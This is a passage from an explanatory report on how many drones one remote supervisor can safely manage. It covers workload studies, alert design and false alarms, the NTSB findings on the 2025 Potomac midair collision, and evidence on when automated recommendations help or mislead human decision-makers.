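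The researchers used body sensors to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100. Overall workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets. They rated the pilots' situation awareness as good to very good and concluded that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse.

The result makes sense because Wing's drones fly their routes and handle most unexpected events themselves, so the pilots spent most of their time watching for crewed aircraft on a traffic display. One helicopter takes about as much effort to track with 76 drones below it as with 30. In the capacity formula, each drone's neglect time is so long that the number of drones hardly matters, and the shared airspace sets the limit.

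The researchers also compared these estimates with a computer model, which they ran using the average number of drones from each type of session. In the model, the work of monitoring grows with the logarithm of the number of drones:

Workload = workload for one drone × (1 + 0.5 × ln(number of drones))

Going from 30 drones to 76, about 2.5 times as many, raises this part of the workload by only 17 per cent. With the unexpected events added, the model still predicted overload in every condition, so it overestimated how often these pilots would be overloaded.

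"Debunk" is too strong for this evidence, though. Six pilots is a small sample, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove there isn't one. The researchers calculated beforehand that six pilots would give an 89 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of one kind. But every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, so practice may have hidden some of the extra difficulty. The average of 76 also combines about 90 drones in the first week of testing with 62 in the second, a gap the researchers could not explain.

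The awareness questions were easy. The pilots answered the same three questions in every ten-minute segment, and the right answer to two of them was usually "no". For the third, naming any aircraft on the display counted as correct when no crewed aircraft was on a conflicting course.

The pilots' response to bad weather is more worrying, because it was the one event that affected the whole fleet. They were supposed to pause operations, and they knew roughly when the weather report would change. A few still hadn't paused when the researchers questioned them more than two minutes after the update, probably because they hadn't noticed it. Even with a comfortable workload, a pilot who misses bad weather has failed at the most important part of the job. The delay may have occurred because the report appeared as a line of coded text on a slide instead of in Wing's usual weather tools.

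### Inspection drones that need more help

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found a clearer drawback to larger fleets. They gave six experienced drone pilots a mixed-reality headset showing a miniature city, where drones followed planned waypoints to inspect buildings. The pilots sometimes had to reroute the drones, or fly one by hand after it lost satellite navigation. Each pilot did three seven-minute missions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. The researchers froze each mission three times to ask questions, following the SAGAT method.

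| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Bedford workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones effectively while keeping their situation awareness. The table supports five better than ten, because most of the drop in awareness of drone status came between five and ten drones. But ten drones inspected nearly twice as many points as five, so a company that measured only output would see no reason to stop at five.

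Output per drone may have been lower with 15 drones because they were running out of buildings to inspect. They covered about 480 of the 532 points available. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation and warn that it can be mistaken for a limit on the person's ability.

The pilots changed how they worked as the fleet grew. With five drones, they had time to improve the plan. With 15, one said his priority was to keep every drone safe, and he had little attention left for anything else. Another said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it", and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator. The sample was again six people. Navigation failures also became more frequent as the fleet grew, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more drones from the effect of more faults, although in practice the two usually occur together.

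The differences between these studies are easier to understand if one counts demands on the supervisor instead of aircraft. An inspection drone sometimes needs a pilot to fly it by hand, and an air taxi under instrument rules needs someone to answer air traffic control. Wing's pilots did neither, and in the trial they didn't have to talk to staff at the launch sites, which they would do on a normal shift. Similarly, DRONELIFE (2026) reports that in research from a July 2025 meeting of a NASA-sponsored working group on multi-aircraft operations, communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did.

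### What ratio do regulators allow?

The United States has no general approved ratio of drones to operators for drone delivery. Section 107.35 of the current small-drone rules bars one person from operating several drones at once, according to ASSURE (2021), a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA. The FAA can waive this rule, which is how one operator can fly a light show with hundreds of drones. A delivery company's limit therefore depends on its own permission and the conditions attached to it. The draft Part 108 rule would set limits for the new flight coordinators.

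Companies' ratios are comparable only if they count the same thing. In the larger Wing session, the fleet had 446 drones, the simulator allowed one pilot up to 200 in flight, and an average of 76 were flying. A company could report any of these numbers in a press release. The researchers chose the limit of 200, without FAA involvement, to produce the traffic they wanted.

Regulators also lack a settled way to test a proposed ratio. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* describes a subgroup that is still developing simulations to quantify when people must intervene. Fleet operators could use these simulations to check their safety before applying for certification.

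### Sharing the aircraft among several supervisors

A company can also have a team of supervisors share a larger fleet. This is called m:N, where m is the number of remote pilots and N is the number of aircraft. For example, two supervisors could share eight drones instead of supervising four each.

Sharing work helps most when one supervisor has more problems to handle than another. Suppose four of one supervisor's drones need two minutes of attention each, all at once. Alone, the supervisor reaches the last drone after six minutes. If a colleague takes two of the drones, the last one waits two minutes, or three if the handover takes a minute first.

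But if a storm affects all eight drones, the last ones wait six minutes whether or not the supervisors share them. Sharing doesn't increase the supervisors' total attention, so it doesn't protect against the events most likely to overwhelm a single supervisor. It also works only if the colleague has time to spare, and a company that uses sharing to justify fewer supervisors may use up that time.

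Every transfer of a drone between supervisors risks losing information or confusing responsibility. The new supervisor has not been following the flight and may not know, for example, that the drone is on an odd route because its usual vertiport is closed. Each supervisor may also think the other is responsible for the drone. This is also a legal problem, because someone has to be the pilot in command at every moment.

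In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff studied handovers between remote pilots of large uncrewed cargo aircraft by taking experts through scenarios on paper. Handovers came up in every phase of flight. The open questions included who should accept an aircraft, which aircraft an overloaded pilot should release, and where and when the transfer should happen. A tabletop study like this can reveal problems, but not how often they would occur or how long a safe handover takes.

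A supervisor most needs to hand over aircraft when there is least time to explain them, so it seems better to transfer them early, when the forecast worsens rather than when the storm arrives. It probably also makes sense for the supervisor to keep a drone in trouble and hand over those following their plans, because the supervisor already understands the troubled drone and a colleague needs a much shorter briefing to take on the others. The new supervisor should explicitly confirm the transfer, and both screens should show who is supervising each aircraft.

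## When do alerts help, and when are they ignored or misread?

Software that raises an alert is usually working from uncertain information. The lunch drone's battery service, for example, predicts the charge on landing from an imperfect sensor and a wind forecast, and its designers had to choose how low the prediction must fall before the supervisor hears about it. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research, sorts the possible results into four:

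| | The battery will fall below its reserve | The battery will last |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alert |
| No alert | Miss | Correct silence |

If the designers make the threshold more sensitive, the service misses fewer failing batteries but gives more false alerts, and a stricter threshold does the opposite. Only better information, such as readings from a more accurate charge sensor, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

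### Why a good detector can give mostly false alerts

Suppose a hazard occurs in 1 of every 1,000 flight segments. The service detects 99 per cent of hazards and gives a false alert on 2 per cent of the safe segments. Over 100,000 segments, the results would be:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No hazard | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

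Only 99 of the 2,097 alerts (4.7 per cent) are real. The service classifies 98 per cent of segments correctly, but most of its alerts are false because there are 999 safe segments for every dangerous one. A supervisor who handles 200 segments a shift would get about four false alerts per shift and a real one about every five shifts. For half the alerts to be real, the share of safe segments that trigger an alert would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

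The threshold may still be a good one. Suppose a missed hazard costs the company a $20,000 drone and each diversion costs $50. A stricter setting might detect 90 per cent of hazards and give false alerts on 0.5 per cent of safe segments.

| Setting | Missed hazards | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 | 1,998 | 4.7% | About $125,000 |
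| Strict | 10 | 500 | 15% | About $230,000 |

The sensitive setting is cheaper if the supervisor diverts the drone at every alert. But if the false alerts lead the supervisor to ignore six of the 99 real ones, the strict setting is cheaper. The best threshold therefore depends on how people respond to the alerts, so designers can't calculate it from the sensor's accuracy alone.

### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

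The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting as if there is a hazard when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means acting as if there is none when the system is silent. Compliance should depend on how often alerts are real, and reliance on how often silence is correct. At the example's sensitive setting, silence is wrong only about once in 98,000 segments, so the supervisor has good reason to rely on it and attend to other drones, though too much reliance is a form of complacency.

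Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested this distinction by tracking where people looked. Four groups flew a simulated drone while searching the ground below. One group had no aid for monitoring the drone's systems, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two had aids that were right 60 per cent of the time. One of these aids gave false alerts, and the other missed failures. The results were consistent with Meyer's distinction, which predicts that false alerts make people less ready to respond, while misses make them keep checking the gauges, so their other work suffers.

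Compliance and reliance are probably not fully separate, though. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated aid. False alerts harmed overall performance more than misses did. They reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses seemed to reduce only reliance. This may be because everyone notices a false alert, but a person may never find out about a miss. In another experiment, with aids that were right between 55 and 100 per cent of the time, both kinds of error reduced both responses, but false alerts mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance.

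An aid that is right 60 per cent of the time is also very poor. Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that people do better with no aid than with one that is less than about 70 per cent reliable. These experiments are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size in a working system, where a supervisor may wait days for a real alert.

False alerts can be preferable to missed ones. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a tracking task similar to flying and a traffic display that warned of conflicts. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less but did better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses were harmful enough to justify about four false alerts for each miss. The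 pilots could check alerts against the traffic display themselves, which may be why the false alerts did less harm.

### Do controllers stop listening?

Air traffic controllers have worked with frequent false alerts for decades. Their radar software raises a conflict alert when it calculates that two aircraft are, or soon will be, too close together. If false alerts always caused a "cry wolf" effect, in which people learn to ignore real alerts, we would expect to see it among controllers.

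Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to examine whether controllers who get more false alerts respond worse to true ones. They classed 47 per cent of the alerts as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true alerts less often or more slowly, and did not let aircraft get too close more often. Many controllers had already acted before the alert sounded.

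This is good evidence that a moderate number of false alerts doesn't necessarily lead people to ignore alerts. It is weaker evidence about high false-alert rates, because about half of these alerts were true, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the battery example. Five facilities is also a small sample for this kind of comparison.

Estimates of how many conflict alerts are useless depend on what researchers count. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of alerts at en-route centres and 44 per cent at terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports, were nuisance alerts. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report on the January 2025 collision near Washington, cites a 2007 study of 607 alerts that put the figure at 81 to 87 per cent.

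The two estimates are probably compatible. In the 2007 study, controllers did not respond to 44 per cent of terminal alerts. When they did act, they acted before the alert 67 per cent of the time. Adding those late alerts gives 44 + (0.67 × 56), or about 82 per cent. The same calculation for en-route centres gives about 87 per cent. The higher figures therefore seem to include alerts about real conflicts that the controller was already dealing with. Such an alert is useless at that moment, but it gives the controller little reason to think the system is wrong.

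Some systems perform far worse. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them false, so a controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. According to FLYING's *NTSB Cites Pilot Error, ATC Shortage in Fatal Las Vegas Midair*, a controller at North Las Vegas issued no advisory before a 2022 collision that killed four people. The controller described frequent conflict alerts but was also fatigued from overtime, so it is unclear how much the alerts mattered.

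False alerts probably do the least harm to people who can check the situation for themselves. A controller looking at two radar targets can often tell at once that they are moving apart. But a drone supervisor whose only information about the battery is the alert has to obey it or guess. A voltage reading beside the alert would help if it came from a different sensor.

### Making alerts easier to use

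The US certification rule for airliners, 14 CFR 25.1322, sorts cockpit alerts by how soon the crew must respond:

| Level | Awareness | Response | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red |
| Caution | Immediate | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Required | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. The rule also requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, and limits other uses of red and amber in the cockpit so that these colours keep their meaning. The rule doesn't cover drone control stations, but its alert levels would suit one. The lunch drone's supervisor could get an advisory when the predicted charge on landing is close to the reserve, a caution when it falls below the reserve, and a warning when the nearer vertiport is about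 to go out of reach.

The case for separating urgent alerts from the rest is strong, but it is less certain how many alert levels are best. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from using three levels of traffic alert instead of two.

A supervisor can hear an alert while looking elsewhere, but the sound also interrupts their work. The same experiments gave some evidence that audible alerts drew pilots away from their main task as false alerts became more common. It therefore seems sensible to use sound only for alerts that need attention within a minute or so, and to show the others silently.

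An alert must also come early enough for a person to notice it, work out what it means and act, and for the aircraft to respond. Noticing can take a long time. In research that the NTSB cites, expert tower controllers took 14 to 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events. But an earlier alert is more likely to be false, because the wind may drop or another aircraft may turn. Designers can partly avoid this problem by giving a quiet alert early and a louder one only if the prediction holds.

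During takeoff, airliners hold back many less urgent alerts because a distraction or an unnecessary stop at high speed can be more dangerous than the fault. But suppression can also block a useful alert, and a suppression rule may stay in the software after the designers' reason for it is outdated.

One fault can set off many alerts, as a faulty sensor did on the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 and damaged so many systems that the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the messages and their procedures. A drone supervisor could face a similar problem if a headwind set off battery alerts on eight drones. A single alert reading "headwind, eight drones affected", with the most urgent drone listed first, would be easier to handle. But if the software wrongly attributed all eight alerts to the headwind, the grouped alert could hide a failing battery on one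 of the drones. There seems to be little direct evidence on grouping alerts for drone fleets.

Designers can also grade alerts by likelihood. With the battery service, "possible shortfall" might mean a 5 per cent chance and "probable shortfall" a 60 per cent chance. In a 2014 laboratory experiment, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded alerts with ordinary on-off alerts. People with graded alerts trusted the system more, complied more, and did better at both the alert task and a second task. When participants could check the underlying data, those with on-off alerts did worse on the second task because of the checking, while those with graded alerts did not. These results are promising for a supervisor with several drones, but likelihood is different from urgency. A 5 per cent chance of a crash in one minute may deserve attention before a 60 per cent chance of a late delivery.

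An alert can command an action when pilots have only seconds to respond. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft by querying their transponders, the radios that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. It first gives a traffic advisory, announced as "Traffic, traffic", to help the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, a command such as "Climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate their commands so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

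Collision-avoidance commands work well because the pilots don't have to diagnose anything and the system chooses only among vertical maneuvers. The commands also have to take priority over other instructions. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a controller told a Russian airliner's crew to descend just before their system commanded a climb. They followed the controller and descended, while a cargo aircraft's crew also descended, as their own system had commanded. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

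### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. About two minutes before the collision, the tower controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, then about 6.5 nautical miles away. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, a practice called visual separation. The controller approved. The NTSB concluded that the instructor pilot had probably identified the wrong aircraft among several lights near the horizon.

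Both crews and the tower had some form of alerting equipment:

| Seconds before the collision | Alert | Why it didn't prevent the collision |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | In a reconstruction, a traffic alert on the helicopter pilots' tablets | Army pilots seldom watched their tablets when flying low on these routes, and could not have heard the sound |
| 26 | Conflict alert in the tower | It looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was |
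| About 20 | "Traffic, traffic" in the jet | It gave no direction, and the airline trained crews not to maneuver on this alert alone |
| Never | A command to the jet's crew to climb or descend | TCAS blocks these commands below 900 feet during descent |

In her presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) called desensitisation to alerts a concern. Controllers at the airport told investigators that they often heard conflict alerts, including for aircraft that were moving apart. Five separate alerts occurred in the 18 minutes before the collision. Still, the tower's part in the collision may not be as simple as a controller ignoring a familiar alarm.

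But the controller spoke to the helicopter crew about six seconds after the alert began, once he had finished an exchange with another helicopter. He later recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan. He asked whether the crew had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter pilots pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight.

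The controller responded fast enough, but he asked a question instead of issuing a safety alert. The aircraft were 1.6 miles apart on converging courses, and he should have issued the alert, according to slides from the NTSB (2026). An alert would have given the jet's position and, if feasible, an immediate instruction such as a turn or climb. The NTSB thought a question took less mental effort at a busy moment. He was handling both airliners and helicopters, and he expected the helicopter to stay clear because its crew had said they could see the jet.

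The evidence suggests that the controller more likely misjudged the alert than ignored it. Desensitisation may still have contributed by making the situation seem less serious than it was, but the investigation can't establish that. The software uses three methods to detect conflicts, based on the aircraft's predicted paths or their present positions, but the alert is the same for all three. An FAA manager said that available improvements could give each method its own colour or sound. That would help the controller see why an alert had occurred, but not necessarily how urgent it was.

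The jet's crew were flying a demanding night approach when they heard "Traffic, traffic". To find the helicopter, they would have had to look down at a display, work out the direction, and then search outside against the city lights. They saw it about one second before impact. The NTSB simulated a different system that uses ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. It would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision and given a second alert at 35 seconds. The crew would have had more time and known where to look, though even an alerted pilot may fail to pick out a helicopter against city lights.

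The block on commands below 900 feet shows that alerts can stay suppressed after some of the original reason has gone. Early versions of TCAS gave arriving crews commands to avoid aircraft that were waiting on the ground to depart. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could prevent many of these nuisance alerts, but nobody lowered the limits. In simulations of this accident with a newer system, ACAS Xa, allowing commands down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. Without that change, ACAS Xa would have given the crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds sooner but no command.

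The 90 per cent figure applies only to this encounter and depends on the crew obeying the command. It doesn't show how many unnecessary commands a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches, where a sudden climb is itself risky. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to find out whether lower limits are feasible before requiring them. Generalised FAA safety studies suggest that ACAS Xa would produce 65 per cent fewer alerts overall than the present system, which may make more sensitive settings near the ground practical. No airline had it in service at the time of the report.

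In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) recommended several changes to alerts:

- The tower's conflict alerts should reflect the severity of the conflict, and controllers should receive training on the improved system.
- Traffic advisories should announce the other aircraft's direction, distance, relative height, and whether it is climbing or descending. Cockpit displays should also show which way it is heading.
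- Aircraft that must broadcast their positions should also carry ADS-B In, with a traffic display and alerts the crew can hear.
- Airliners should change to the newer collision avoidance system, and helicopters in the busiest airspace should carry a version that is still in development.

Better alerts might have prevented this collision, but the NTSB listed the limits of the existing ones only as a contributing factor. Its statement of probable cause starts with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path, and also includes the system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

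J. Todd Inman, a board member, supported the recommendations but was not confident that the new equipment would arrive soon. He warned that technical obstacles remain to fitting ADS-B In to some 5,500 commercial aircraft, and that people can jam or fake the signals. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to write a rule requiring ADS-B In, but repealed that instruction in 2018.

Congressional negotiators have now agreed on another attempt, and the Senate Commerce Committee announced the final text on 7 December 2026 (*Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). Congress still has to pass it. The deadline for ADS-B In would be 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported in November that the airline pilots' union wants the equipment built into the cockpit, with visual and audible alerts,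 rather than on portable devices. The tablets in the helicopter could have alerted the crew 48 seconds before the collision, but only if someone had been looking at them, which supports the union's argument. ADS-B In would not improve the tower's conflict alert, which needs a separate change to the FAA's software.

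## Do machine recommendations and explanations improve human decisions?

An alert reports a problem, while a recommendation also proposes a response. The lunch drone's supervisor might see "divert to the second vertiport" instead of "battery low". People usually do better with recommendations than without them, often because they notice problems sooner or find good options faster. They can do worse when the software does not account for something important that they would have thought of themselves. It is less clear whether explanations help people recognise these cases.

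### Trusting the software in the right cases

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People accept bad advice when they trust software too much and reject good advice when they trust it too little. The right amount of trust varies from case to case. A supervisor might reasonably rely on the diversion software in steady wind, rely on it less in gusts, and ignore its report of whether a vertiport is open if nobody sends it that information.

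If the software recommends the right vertiport 95 times in 100, a supervisor who always follows it is right 95 times. A supervisor who corrects three of the five wrong recommendations but also overrules six right ones is right only 92 times. Overruling the software improves the result only if the supervisor corrects more recommendations than they spoil, which gets harder as the software improves.

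Transparency is supposed to help people choose when to overrule. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three layers of it, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. For the lunch drone, they might read:

- **What the software is doing:** "Diverting to the second vertiport."
- **Why:** "At the planned vertiport, the charge on landing would be 12 per cent. The reserve is 15 per cent."
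- **What it expects, and how sure it is:** "Landing in three minutes with 17 to 24 per cent. Pad status unknown."

The last two words may be the most useful, because they show the supervisor what to check. But an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations often led people, including experts, to trust software blindly. Showing the software's confidence worked better, provided the confidence figures were accurate.

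### Plays

Battiste and colleagues used plays to build their ideas about teamwork into NASA's ground stations. A play is a prepared plan that states a goal, the steps for reaching it, and who does each step. As in team sports, one person calls the play and everyone already knows their part.

The NASA station had 13 plays for problems with an aircraft or the airspace. When a dispatcher selected one, the diversion tool started with weights suited to that problem, and a checklist showed the dispatcher's tasks in white and the machine's in blue. The dispatcher could adjust the weights and had to approve the final action.

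In a battery play for the lunch drone, the software might list the vertiports within reach, the supervisor would confirm that one is open, the software would plot the route, and the supervisor would approve it. If the software proved reliable, the company could later give it some of the supervisor's steps. The main benefit is that people decide how to divide the work before an emergency, but this only works for emergencies that somebody has foreseen.

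Plays came late in NASA's series of six experiments on ground support for single-pilot airliners.

| Participants | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 two-pilot crews | Working side by side or in separate places | Separated pilots were less sure who was doing what |
| 18 two-pilot crews | Side by side, or one pilot on the ground with shared displays | Indicators of who was responsible for what led crews to share more information relevant to decisions |
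| 35 airline pilots | Helping a flight they had been following, or one handed to them cold | No difference in performance |
| 5 dispatchers, 5 pilots | Alerts for a whole fleet and an improved diversion tool | Positive comments, but doubts about the tool's risk ratings |
| 4 dispatchers, 2 pilots | About 30 aircraft, with and without plays and other teaming features | They preferred the teaming features and had lower workload |
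| 12 airline pilots | The same features on a cockpit tablet, or no such features | They preferred the features, but ratings of awareness, workload and trust did not differ |

The doubts in the fourth experiment led to the teaming features. One participant said, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing", and so relied more on personal judgement. The sliders that show the tool's weights are a sensible response.

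Only the last two experiments, with 18 participants in total, compared the teaming features with a station or cockpit that lacked them. Battiste and colleagues report these participants' preferences and workload, but not whether they chose better airports. According to the paper's abstract, the airline pilots reported that the tools reduced their workload, but according to its results section, their workload ratings did not differ.

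### An assistant for four wildfire drones

NASA researchers later added an assistant that could start the exchange itself. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire and the lines bulldozers had cleared around it. Each pilot did four trials of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without. In one trial of each pair, a single drone's battery drained unusually fast, and in the other, a weather inversion reduced visibility for all four.

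The assistant displayed a mission-risk score from 0 to 100, with a small graph of the past four minutes. Scores below 50 were green, 50 to 79 yellow, and 80 or above red. Mission risk meant the risk of a missed deadline, an injury, a lost drone or an unacceptable workload. When the score changed, the assistant sent a chat message, and the pilot could type "why" to learn the cause.

At a score of 50, the assistant recommended a play and preselected it for the drones concerned. The pilot could bring drones back to base, give one drone's remaining route to another, or land at a chosen emergency site. Without the assistant, the pilot had the same plays but had to notice the problem and choose one.

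| Average result | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (SART, maximum 46) | 27.25 | 27.40 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 20.93 | 22.37 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.55 | 4.33 |
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the weather | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

None of the differences in awareness, workload or trust was statistically significant. Pilots tended to prefer the assistant, and nine of the ten strongly agreed that it was useful for this kind of mission. With it, they also agreed more strongly that the station gave them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events (4.7 against 4.0 out of 5, p = 0.045). But this was one of several comparisons, and a result this close to the usual threshold could easily be due to chance.

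The researchers report no significant difference in performance either, which seems too cautious for the battery fault. Eight pilots acted on it only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant made no difference, the chance of all eight results favouring it would be 1 in 256. The evidence is weaker for the weather problem, which five pilots acted on only when they had the assistant. Those who responded to the weather took 34 seconds on average with the assistant and 67 without, but these averages leave out the five unassisted pilots who never responded.

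Without the assistant, most pilots failed to notice a dying battery, yet they rated their awareness just as high as with it. This is the weakness of self-ratings described earlier. Dulchinos and colleagues also suspect that SART wasn't sensitive enough. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest reduction in workload, and the task was so easy that there was little workload to reduce.

Dulchinos and colleagues call the study exploratory, and its main purpose was to try out methods. It shows fairly well that pilots who get a message about a failing battery respond more often than pilots who get none. Pilots had either all three of the score, the recommendation and the "why" query or none of them, so the study can't show how much each contributed, and an ordinary battery alarm might have worked just as well.

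The study also can't show whether pilots would reject bad advice, because the researchers scripted the risk changes and matched each recommendation to the problem. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommendations in both trials, and the tenth acted before receiving one. We would expect this result from either good judgement or automation bias.

### When the recommendation is wrong

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what happens when the software is wrong. Thirty airline pilots planned routes around bad weather in four cases. Ten sketched their own routes, and the computer worked out the fuel and time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The other ten had both tools and an automatic suggestion at the start of each case.

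On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer first suggested flying east, between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. It treated the forecast as certain, so it calculated that the path would be clear. Four of the ten pilots given automatic suggestions chose this route, as did three of the ten who could request suggestions and one of the ten who only sketched routes.

People often cite the 40 per cent figure without mentioning that 10 per cent of unaided pilots made the same mistake. With ten pilots in each group, a gap between four and one would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time, so this case alone doesn't prove the suggestion did harm. The pilots' comments make harm more plausible. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions explored more than one direction in detail. Several rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, then returned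 to the computer's route without examining it as strictly. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. In an earlier case, pilots who sketched their own routes had to zoom in and choose each leg, so they saw how close the storm was and wondered whether the forecast was right. Pilots who were given a finished route mostly looked at the whole map and saw a line that avoided the storm.

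The suggestions also helped. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south of a storm into a headwind, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Only one of the twenty pilots with computer-generated routes made that choice.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem thirty years later. They gave 32 professional pilots one of four versions of a diversion tool, eight pilots to each. All versions had a table of nearby airports, and one had nothing else. The second also recommended up to three airports in an emergency. The third gave continuous hints, marking possible problems in yellow and red even during normal flight, but recommended nothing. The fourth gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

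In the hardest scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the software's top recommendation was Hanover. The recommendation did not account for the many other aircraft that would also divert there.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to show that hints protect people. The hints also influenced some pilots to avoid airports marked red for a slightly wet runway, even though they considered the wetness harmless.

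The researchers had told every pilot that the software used only the information in the table. Most pilots with recommendations still overlooked the traffic, so a general warning about what software leaves out probably does little when pilots are deciding. A "traffic not checked" note beside Hanover might do more, though the study didn't test one.

After an engine failure, pilots with hints, recommendations or both decided about one and a half to two minutes sooner than those with the plain table, although the result for recommendations alone narrowly missed statistical significance. Pilots decided no faster with recommendations than with hints, apparently because they had to check the recommendations. In a medical emergency, pilots with both aids decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but this difference also narrowly missed significance. Many had already chosen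 an airport during normal flight and used the recommendation to confirm their choice.

### One plan, several plans, or a check on the person's plan

These experiments suggest different ways for software to give the same advice.

| Design | What the lunch drone's supervisor sees | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | "Divert to the second vertiport" | Fast | The supervisor may not think of anything better |
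| Several plans | Second vertiport: 21 per cent on landing, pad unknown. Third: 17 per cent, pad free | Encourages comparison | All the plans may share a flaw |
| Critique | The supervisor picks a fourth vertiport, and the software warns that the drone would land with 11 per cent | Starts from what the supervisor knows | Takes longer, and may miss a better option |

Layton and colleagues suggested showing the best route in each direction, such as north and south of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered. *Usability of Pre-Flight Planning Interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider Tools* (Feldman, Martin and colleagues, 2023) likewise proposes offering drone operators more than one route to keep them active. Neither team tested the idea. Zhang's results are discouraging, because six of eight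 pilots took the top airport even though the tool could recommend three. The software ranked every airport by the same criteria, so a longer list couldn't reveal the missing criterion.

Offering several plans is more likely to help if they differ in ways that matter and the software doesn't rank them. The display could also show every workable solution. Zohrevandi (2022), in *Real-Time Visual Analytics Interfaces to Strengthen Human-Automation Collaboration*, designed displays that show air traffic controllers which changes of heading or climb rate would keep two aircraft apart. Controllers could then follow their own strategies within those limits.

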